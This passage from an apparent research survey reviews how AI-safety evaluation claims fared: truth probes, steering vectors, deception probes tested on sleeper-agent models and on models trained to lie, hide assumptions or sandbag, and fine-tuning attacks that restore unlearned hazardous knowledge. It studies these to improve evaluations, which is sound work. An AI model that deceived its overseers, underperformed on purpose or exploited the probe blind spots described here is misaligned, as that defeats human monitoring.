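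Another feature was active on ungrammatical text in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Several sentences that it flagged were labelled grammatical but looked wrong to the researchers. They asked three AI models to judge 1,000 sentences from the collection, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the AI models more often than logistic regression did.

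This last comparison is weaker than it looks because it favors classifiers that learned the original labels badly. One that had learned them perfectly would get every disputed sentence wrong, while one that guessed would get half of them right. On the full set of corrected labels, the feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

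The researchers later found that logistic regression could expose both problems. When they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the supposed detector of AI writing responded most to punctuation. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. But the researchers had already learned from the SAE features what to look for, so this does not show that they would have noticed the problems without them. SAEs also have some practical advantages. Public websites provide descriptions of their features, and one dataset can point to several features, whereas an ordinary probe combines everything into a single direction.

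Marks puts more weight on a related use, removing a known influence that is hard to isolate with data. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that relied partly on gender to predict people's professions from short biographies. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without labelled data that separated gender from profession. A later study found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but argues that the method could still help where no such shortcut exists. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, since developers could usually put the same effort into creating the missing data.

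SAEs need to be compared with strong baselines for discovery as much as for detection. Marks reports that in an auditing game his own group ran, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. A direct test would give two groups the same model or dataset with an undisclosed flaw, let only one group use SAE features, and compare what each found in the same amount of time.

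## Truth detectors, deception detectors and steering vectors on new data

An SAE produces many directions, which researchers must then interpret. Other methods look for a single direction for a concept chosen in advance, such as truth, honesty or deception. A high score on the original data shows that the direction correlates with truth in those texts, but it may correlate equally well with something else, such as a style of wording or an instruction in the prompt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need new data in which truth and the other feature don't vary together.

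### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false and nobody can supply the right answer. They reasoned that truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In particular, a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

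CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The researchers record the activations at the last token and subtract the average for all "Yes" texts or all "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply tell the two endings apart. A linear probe then converts the activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over questions of

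(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. Outputting 0.5 for everything gives a loss of 0.25, while p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Neither term uses the correct answers. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which meant that no probe could score below 50%.

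They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for every model except T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The second column shows the models' own answers, adjusted so that each model gives both answers equally often. The fourth column shows results for a method that drops the consistency loss and classifies by the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. The last column shows results for an ordinary probe trained with labels.

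| Model | Own answers | CCS | Direction of most variation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS was four points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much from one wording to another. Without T5, the average gain was under two points.

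The direction also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers caution that the drop may come from the unusual prompt and not from imitation of the errors, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. They also did not test CCS on models that lie.

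#### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency argument does not single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, equal to 1 or 0, and define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. A probe can therefore achieve zero loss by tracking whether the question mentions a fruit, or even the result of a coin flip made separately for each question. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, some probe sorts them that way and has the same loss, provided the loss is slightly corrected.

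The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of texts. CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, as in the original paper, but accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. The simpler methods sorted the texts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. Some of these probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

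A direction that responds to "Banana" alone would not produce this result. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so they would get the same probability, and the loss would be high. The activations must also register which combination of word and answer occurred. This complicates the interpretation of a second experiment, in which a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review at random and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched, rather than a representation of what Alice believes.

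The effect was weaker when the distraction was less explicit. In a third experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies in the solved examples. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her pattern of wrong answers on new texts about companies, but the simpler methods remained highly accurate. An instruction-tuned model showed the clear pattern found in Chinchilla only after several emphatic repetitions of Alice's opinion.

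These results overturn the claim that consistency identifies knowledge, but not the original accuracy figures. The labelled probe worked well in all the experiments. The useful part of CCS seems to be the paired texts rather than the loss. Burns and colleagues' results already suggested this, because the direction of most variation came within about a point of CCS's accuracy on average. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more questions than independent methods with the same accuracy would.

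*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the normalisation step as the weak point of CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and CCS implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. A better normalisation could remove distractions like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. It is useful for a capable model to represent what many people and groups believe, and those beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own.

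### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell. The method uses labelled statements to train probes, which are small neural networks that classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell had already tested their probes on topics absent from the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this test on LLaMA 30B with good results, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

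| Statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on a new topic | 81.0–82.6% | 72.2–76.6% |
| Negated | 37.3–40.8% | 43.1–55.5% |
| Negated, with more training data | 52.6–60.1% | 56.7–62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe whose output didn't change when "not" was added would have been wrong on the negated facts wherever it was right on the originals, and would have scored about 18%. The real probes partly accounted for the word. For the last row, Levinstein and Herrmann added the ordinary versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements on the other topic. Accuracy was still not far above guessing.

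Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs made from a statement and its negation. The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probes gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each group were true. The probes had learned to recognise negation, which satisfies the consistency loss perfectly. The normalisation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann think a more sophisticated version might.

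The results show that these probes had not found a general representation of truth in LLaMA 30B, though the model may still have one. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more varied negations in the training data would produce better probes, and they also argue that language models could well have beliefs.

Their main worry is that researchers can label a statement only if its truth is clear to them, so the training data leave out disputed and ambiguous statements. In the remaining data, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easy to verify", so a probe for any of these properties would score well. Adding negated sentences rules out one rival explanation but not the rest. CCS has the same problem, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad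 (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, have since identified three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and proposed a method that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### Steering vectors

Researchers could also use a direction for honesty to make a model more honest. Early papers reported that steering vectors could move models towards traits such as honesty, sycophancy and positive sentiment. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that this work mostly reported average effects on the kind of prompt used to produce the vector.

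Tan and colleagues tested a popular steering method, contrastive activation addition. Each example is a question with two answers, one of which shows the trait being steered. As in AxBench, the steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer. To steer the model, they add v, scaled by a factor λ, to the activations at the last token. They used 40 datasets on behaviour and personality, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B (which the earlier work had used) and Qwen-1.5-14B.

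For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the trait's answer by subtracting the raw score it gave the other option from the score it gave that answer. They did this at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. They call the line's slope steerability. It is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect. For example, if the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1.

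An average slope can hide failures. Suppose a vector has a slope of 2 on 55% of questions and −1 on the other 45%. The average is 0.65, which looks like moderate success, but the vector would push the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that in several datasets, the vector had the reverse effect on nearly 50% of questions. Other datasets, such as one on accepting correction, had a high typical slope, but the effect still varied widely from question to question.

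The figure of nearly 50% has two possible explanations. The vector may have failed to capture the trait at all, in which case the slopes would scatter around zero and about half would be negative by chance. Tan and colleagues consider this likely for many datasets. In other datasets, the slopes formed two separate groups, sometimes with one below zero, which looks like a real effect that works in opposite directions on different questions.

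Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the examples so that the answer showing the trait was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. The models were still easier to steer towards some answers than others. Steering worked better towards B in the dataset on accepting correction and towards A in one on self-awareness, so no single adjustment would fix both. The answer's letter and whether it was "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

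The vectors transferred to new prompts better than these results might suggest. Tan and colleagues added instructions encouraging or discouraging the trait to the prompts, then applied the original vectors. Steerability was lower on average with the new prompts but strongly related to steerability with the old ones (the rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means that both tests put the datasets in the same order). Largely the same traits were steerable in both models (a correlation of 0.769), so the dataset matters more than the model.

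Steering vectors transferred somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts. The correlations are weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but the pattern matters because developers mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

The study narrows the early claims by showing that steering vectors have a reliable effect for only some traits and prompts. An average effect on one dataset is not enough to identify which ones. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and a change in the scores does not always change the model's choice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still lists replication on more models as future work. It also leaves open whether many steering methods fail because the kind of change they make does not match how the model represents the behaviour.

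### Probes for strategic deception

Detecting deception is harder to test than detecting falsehood, because researchers need examples of a model that misleads someone on purpose. Anthropic made such examples by training "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024 it reported that linear probes could predict when these models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. It built the probes from pairs as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and "no", using no information about the trigger.

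In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research extended the idea to models without such training. They trained a probe on activations recorded while Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to be honest or deceptive. They already tested for transfer, using different scenarios in which the model deceived without a direct instruction, such as concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

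*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found an error in the part of the released code that sets the detection threshold. The original paper had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. After the correction, it caught 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a company monitoring a model would need one and would miss about a quarter of deceptive answers instead of at most one in 25.

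#### Scores before and after transfer

The table gives each detector's AUROC on the kind of data used to develop it and on a different kind. The first three rows come from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained its probes on instructed lies and tested them on two other datasets combined. The last three come from Cooney and colleagues, who tuned their detectors on lies told under instruction or pressure and then applied them to models trained to lie.

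| Detector | Familiar kind of lie | New kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| Difference in means, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 |
| Apollo's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figure of 0.722 combines two very different results that are more informative separately. On the AI Liar dataset, four of the five probes scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. On Roleplaying, in which the deception depends on the content of the answer, the best score was 0.706. Pooling the datasets can itself lower the AUROC, because deceptive answers from one dataset are then compared with honest answers from the other, and a probe may give generally higher scores to one dataset.

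*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* offers an explanation. The honest and deceptive examples in its training data contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, and AI Liar also defines deception by context. A probe can therefore do well on both by detecting an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. That clue is missing from Roleplaying. Apollo's probe had nonetheless scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the study suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly.

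Cooney and colleagues' results support that suggestion, at least for lies that models are prompted to tell. They tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, and all four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But they cite a study in which probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so capability is not the only factor.

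Some studies have found much better transfer. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe works across model families and across ways of eliciting the lie. A probe trained only on English had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Because the prompts that asked for lies were longer, the researchers padded the honest ones with neutral text to match their length, and the result held. This rules out prompt length as the explanation, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction to lie. That instruction means the same in every language, so a probe that detected only the instruction would transfer just as well.

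#### Are the probes wrong or just narrowly trained?

More varied training data might fix a probe that fails because its original data were too uniform. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found AUROC scores of at least 0.998 at every model size it tested. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, that study's probes failed when their training data covered too few styles, and adding more styles fixed them. This narrows the criticism, because a failure caused by style does not mean that the model lacks a general signal of deception.

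Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a probe's training data often contained a usable signal for detecting deception. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept only a few. With the right few, a probe did nearly as well on a new dataset as one trained directly on that dataset. The directions an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data.

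To pick components without labels from the new dataset, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. They report the result as a share of the possible improvement:

share = (new score − original score) ÷ (score of a probe trained on the test data − original score).

Yoo and Skapars's method helps, but how much depends on the kind of deception. On reports about insider trading, it closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and one trained on the test data. If those probes scored 0.60 and 0.90, for example, closing 78% of the gap would give about 0.83. On sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the method closed only 25% of the gap.

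More varied training data has not been a general solution either. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception had partly different representations in the model. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on that group's more varied data, its typical balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

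*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a case in which more data of the same kind would not help. If every training example comes from a task that calls for truthful answers, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, and the probe could be tracking either. These two possibilities give opposite predictions on a task that prescribes a lie. Levinstein and Herrmann raised the same problem about "true and commonly believed". It can only be resolved with training examples in which the true answer and the prescribed answer differ.

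### When the labels do not mark deception

A detector can also get a low score because the test data is mislabelled. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying if it still represents the sky as blue, but not if it has come to represent the sky as green or has learned the sentence as a reflex. A test set that labels all three cases as lies would count a detector's correct answers on the last two as errors.

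If a share m of the answers labelled as lies are sincere, and a perfect lie detector scores them like honest answers, its AUROC would be 1 − m/2. With 30% of the lie labels wrong, the perfect detector would score 0.85. Wrong labels can also raise the score of a detector that responds to something other than lying, so good results are as hard to interpret as bad ones.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced the method of detecting lies by asking a model unrelated questions. It includes a check in which wrong answers replaced a truthful model's correct ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, which was the right result because the model had not chosen to say anything false.

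Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Models in one family were trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. A model that holds such a belief should use it when relevant, such as when choosing between the French forms "allé" and "allée". One model trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

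The researchers then trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some hid their assumptions about the user's gender, some underperformed at mathematics, and the rest concealed other habits. Each model mentioned its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denied it in its answer. On new tasks, the models with hidden gender assumptions acted on them in 60% of cases for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

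The lower scores in the table come from these models. Wrong labels alone seem unlikely to explain why Apollo's probe scored 0.75. Half of the supposed lies would have to be sincere, and even a perfect detector of real lies could not then exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.75. An AI judge that read each model's chain of thought reached 0.82. The judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected training examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief, but its score suggests that most of the labels were right.

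Most of the failure must therefore lie with the detectors. In another experiment, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models written instructions to hide the user's gender instead of training them to do so. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracy near chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

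On the trained models, Apollo's probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But a threshold set on ordinary conversations almost never separated them, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.52. A detector that correctly passed 99% of honest answers would get that score if it caught only 5% of the lies.

For comparison, Anthropic found that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, including on lies the model had been fine-tuned to tell. Its best method raised this to 0.88. These results do not show that asking works better than probing, because the probes were tested on different data, but a probe for trained lies should have to outperform asking on the same data.

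The high AUROC of deception probes on Apollo's original scenarios still stands for one large model. In these studies, however, the probes did not reliably carry over to smaller models, to deception that depends on the content of an answer, or to lies that come from training.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. For instance, a model that had traded on a secret tip could truthfully list the public reasons for buying the same shares. A truth probe would correctly classify every sentence as true and miss the deception.

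## What separates the evaluations that held from those that misled

Deception probes worked on the scenarios their developers chose and less well on others. In most of the earlier cases too, the result held on its first test, but the claim went beyond that test. The table compares fourteen such claims, some from original papers and some from follow-up studies. Each row describes the tests behind the claim when its authors made it. A dash marks an entry that does not apply or is unclear from the studies, and "standing" means no independent team has yet tested the claim.

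| Claim | Strongest baseline | New data in the test | Recovery effort | Null baseline | Models | Tested by | Scope stated | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU removes hazardous knowledge | Three unlearning methods | Exam questions instead of papers | Small | No | 3 | Developers | Partly | Overturned |
| Retraining recovers most unlearned facts | Original model, retrained | Unrelated facts | Many settings | Yes | 2 | Others | Yes | Upheld |
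| TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps | Earlier defences | Longer attacks than in training | Large | No | 1 | Developers | Not in the abstract | Overturned |
| Filtering pretraining data gives lasting protection | Unfiltered models | Closely related texts | Up to 10,000 steps | No | Several, one size | Developers | Yes | Narrowed |
| Filtering's resistance is only an artefact | Unfiltered model | Held-out questions | 293 steps | No | 2 | Others | Not in the introduction | Narrowed |
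| Refusal training is shallow | Base models | Supplied openings | Openings and fine-tuning | In effect | 2 pairs | Others | Not in the abstract | Upheld for many chat models |
| Some SAE features steer as labelled | None | Chosen prompts | – | No | 1 | Developers | Yes | Upheld |
| Prompting steers better than SAEs | Prompting | Separate instructions | – | No | 2, one family | Others | Not in the title | Upheld |
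| Selected SAE features rival LoRA | LoRA scores from AxBench | Held-back layer and forums | – | Random features | 1 | Others | Yes | Narrowed |
| SAE probes are a useful addition | Five probes | Over 60 datasets | – | No | 1 family | Others | Yes | Overturned |
| SAE probes add nothing on average | Five probes, chosen in advance | Eight shifted datasets | – | No | 2 | Others | Yes | Standing |
| Random SAEs match trained ones | Trained SAEs | – | – | Subject of the test | 2 | Others | Not in the first abstract | Narrowed |
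| CCS finds what models know | Labelled probe | Ten datasets | – | No | 6 | Developers | Partly | Overturned |
| Probes detect strategic deception | – | New scenarios | – | – | 1 | Developers | – | Narrowed |

### Testing each explanation

Each of the middle seven columns covers a feature that might explain the verdicts. A feature can't be a general explanation if any claim had the good form of it and still misled, or lacked the good form and still held.

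Strong baselines matter most when the claim is that one method beats another. The post's conclusion in favour of SAE probes was withdrawn after a fairer comparison. AxBench included prompting, the established method, and its ranking held. Jørgensen and Hansen concede in their rebuttal that SAE steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". CCS was also compared with strong baselines, but none of those comparisons could show whether it had found knowledge. The first demonstrations of SAE steering had no baseline, but they held because they included no claim that it was better than other methods.

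Kantamneni and colleagues recommend working as hard on the baselines as on the new method. They list three earlier studies in which SAEs succeeded on practical tasks. Each study examined one example in detail, and the quality of the baselines varied.

New test data helps if it separates the claimed property from the most likely alternative explanation. The ten datasets behind CCS differed mainly in topic, so a probe could do well on all of them without tracking knowledge. Adding a random word to film reviews was a smaller change, but it exposed the problem. The test with unrelated facts held up because it had ruled out the obvious alternative, that retraining had taught the model the answers. AxBench drew its tuning and scoring instructions from the same collection, so they differed only modestly, but prompting's lead has survived.

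The effort spent on recovery doesn't fully explain which evaluations held, either. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is the first robust method "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That evaluation was large, but modest changes to the fine-tuning procedure still broke the safeguard. Łucki and colleagues varied the attack more systematically. They used 5 to 1,000 examples of hazardous texts, harmless texts from the retain set and Wikipedia articles to compare recovery with and without data that might teach the answers. No claim of resistance to attack in the table held in full after only a small recovery effort.

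A null baseline is useful only if it is uninformative. Korznikov and colleagues built their study around null baselines, but one of them could still learn a good deal. Their interpretability comparison also used a single training run per version. AxBench's ranking held even though it had no null baseline.

The number of models tested explains the least about which evaluations held and which misled. CCS was tested on six models, more than any other claim with a stated count, while the SAE steering demonstrations used one. Repeating a measurement on more models can show that the result replicates, but not what the measurement means. It does test how widely a method works, and Jørgensen and Hansen's own attempt on Llama limited their result to Gemma.

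Who ran the tests seems to be only a partial guide to which claims held. Developers tested their own methods in six rows, and only one of those claims held in full. Other teams made the remaining eight claims, of which three held and one is standing. But outside teams also overstated their results, as when Rosati and colleagues called the resistance from filtering an artefact. And some developers reported results against their own interest. Wu and colleagues, for example, entered their own method, ReFT-r1, in AxBench and reported that prompting beat it.

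A paper that stated its scope could still mislead if other sentences went beyond the evidence, as Li and colleagues' statement about jailbroken models did. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, claimed little more than they had shown.

### The form of the claim

The type of claim, which these columns don't record, fits the verdicts better. Three of the four upheld claims are that something exists or can happen: some SAE features steer as labelled, retraining can bring back unlearned facts, and a harmful opening can keep a chat model from refusing. The fourth compares average scores on a fixed list of concepts. By contrast, a claim that a safeguard removes or withstands something covers every attack within its scope, so a single successful attack refutes it.

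This also explains much of the difference between developers and outside teams. Critics usually claim to have found a way past a protection, which is easier to prove than the developers' usual claim that it works. When critics made broad claims, later evidence or their own data usually narrowed those too.

Evaluation quality still matters when claims have the same form. TAR and data filtering were both presented as protection, but *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering more thoroughly than TAR had been tested, and re-testing narrowed the claim for filtering less.

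### Faulty experiments and overstated results

Some of the failures came from flaws in the experiments. A code error affected the deception probe's detection rate, Deeb and Roger's birthday data contained duplicate names, and Bricken and colleagues used a weak baseline. Correcting the code, data or baseline is enough to fix such problems.

In other cases, the experiment was sound but the abstract went further than the results supported, as when Qi and colleagues used the word "universally" and Doshi and Cooper Stickland led with a tenfold increase in accuracy. They could have fixed these sentences without collecting more data.

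The problem with RMU and CCS was instead that their scores did not measure the claimed property. The original papers reported the scores accurately, and other teams obtained much the same ones. Researchers needed a new kind of test to expose these failures of construct validity.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such weaknesses in language-model benchmarks generally. They found 2,189 candidate papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined the property it measured, chose its test items, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

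Most papers (78.2%) defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those used a contested definition (about 37% of all papers). Alignment benchmarks often used contested definitions, for example of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of all papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar properties.

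Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others often cannot tell whether a small difference is due to chance. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any part of the test set, so most of the results cannot support a bound on the failure rate without further assumptions.

Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring unrelated skills separately, such as whether a model can follow the answer format. Doing so would have explained one low score in the unlearning studies. The model unlearned with LLMU answered only about 2% of the Farsi cybersecurity questions before translation, so its low accuracy mainly reflected missing answers.

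The review depends on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at these conferences. More importantly for this comparison, Bean and colleagues recorded practices but did not check whether better practices led to conclusions that later held. Their figures show that many benchmarks have weak support for what they are said to measure, but not how many conclusions are wrong as a result.

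### Can altering a model predict other failures?

Developers cannot test a safeguard against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether changing a model's weights or activations could instead predict how it would perform under hostile inputs not used in its unlearning.

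They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, targeting the hazardous biology in WMDP. For each method they saved eight versions at even intervals during training, and they added a public TAR model, which made 65 models. Each one faced five attacks through its input and six that altered its weights or activations. To compare the unlearning methods, Che and colleagues used this score:

score = [(hazardous accuracy before − after) − (general ability before − after)] ÷ (hazardous accuracy before − accuracy from guessing).

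A perfect method scores 1, and the unchanged model scores 0. RMU lowered hazardous accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.06, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84. TAR lowered hazardous accuracy almost as much, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

The table shows percent accuracy on the hazardous questions for the best version of each method. Each attack column gives the result of the most successful attack of that kind.

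| Method | No attack | Input attack | Altered weights or activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
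| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Representation rerouting had the highest score, and hostile inputs had little effect on it, but altering the model restored most of the model's accuracy. A developer who tested only with hostile inputs would have had little warning of this.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much accuracy as the best of the five input attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied another input attack, known only to its affiliated co-authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of how badly a model could fail under input attacks.

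Caution alone is easy to achieve, however. A tester who simply assumed that every attack would restore the original 70% accuracy would also have been cautious for all eight methods in the table, since no input attack brought accuracy above 39%. The count of 64 out of 65 does not show that fine-tuning improves on this null baseline.

The correlations are more informative because they show whether the tests can identify the more vulnerable models. Results from pruning (deleting selected weights), fine-tuning on harmless text and disturbing the activations all tended to rise and fall with those from the input attacks. The relationship was weaker for the institute's attack but remained for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. With four predictors, adding results from altered models raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case input results from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest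 gain.

The 65 models also provide far fewer than 65 independent tests, because the eight versions from one method's training have a lot in common and every model came from Llama 3 8B. Che and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they repeated the experiment with nine models from other developers, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

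The study's evidence is stronger on the recovery of unlearned knowledge. With at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples, models regained more than 30 percentage points under every unlearning method that had preserved general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. The co-authors included inventors of two of the methods, ELM and RepNoise, so the finding did not come only from critics of unlearning. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which could have taught the models a little, but one step on 64 examples could teach them very little. Barez and colleagues cite six other papers that report quick relearning.

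TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks better, as its developers had intended. Only one of nine raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the model struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers faced a similar run of failed claims in 2018. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Attack programs usually find such changes with gradients, which measure how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

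*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had argued that its method was robust even if the attacker had full access to the network. Seven of the defences made the gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions set in the original papers.

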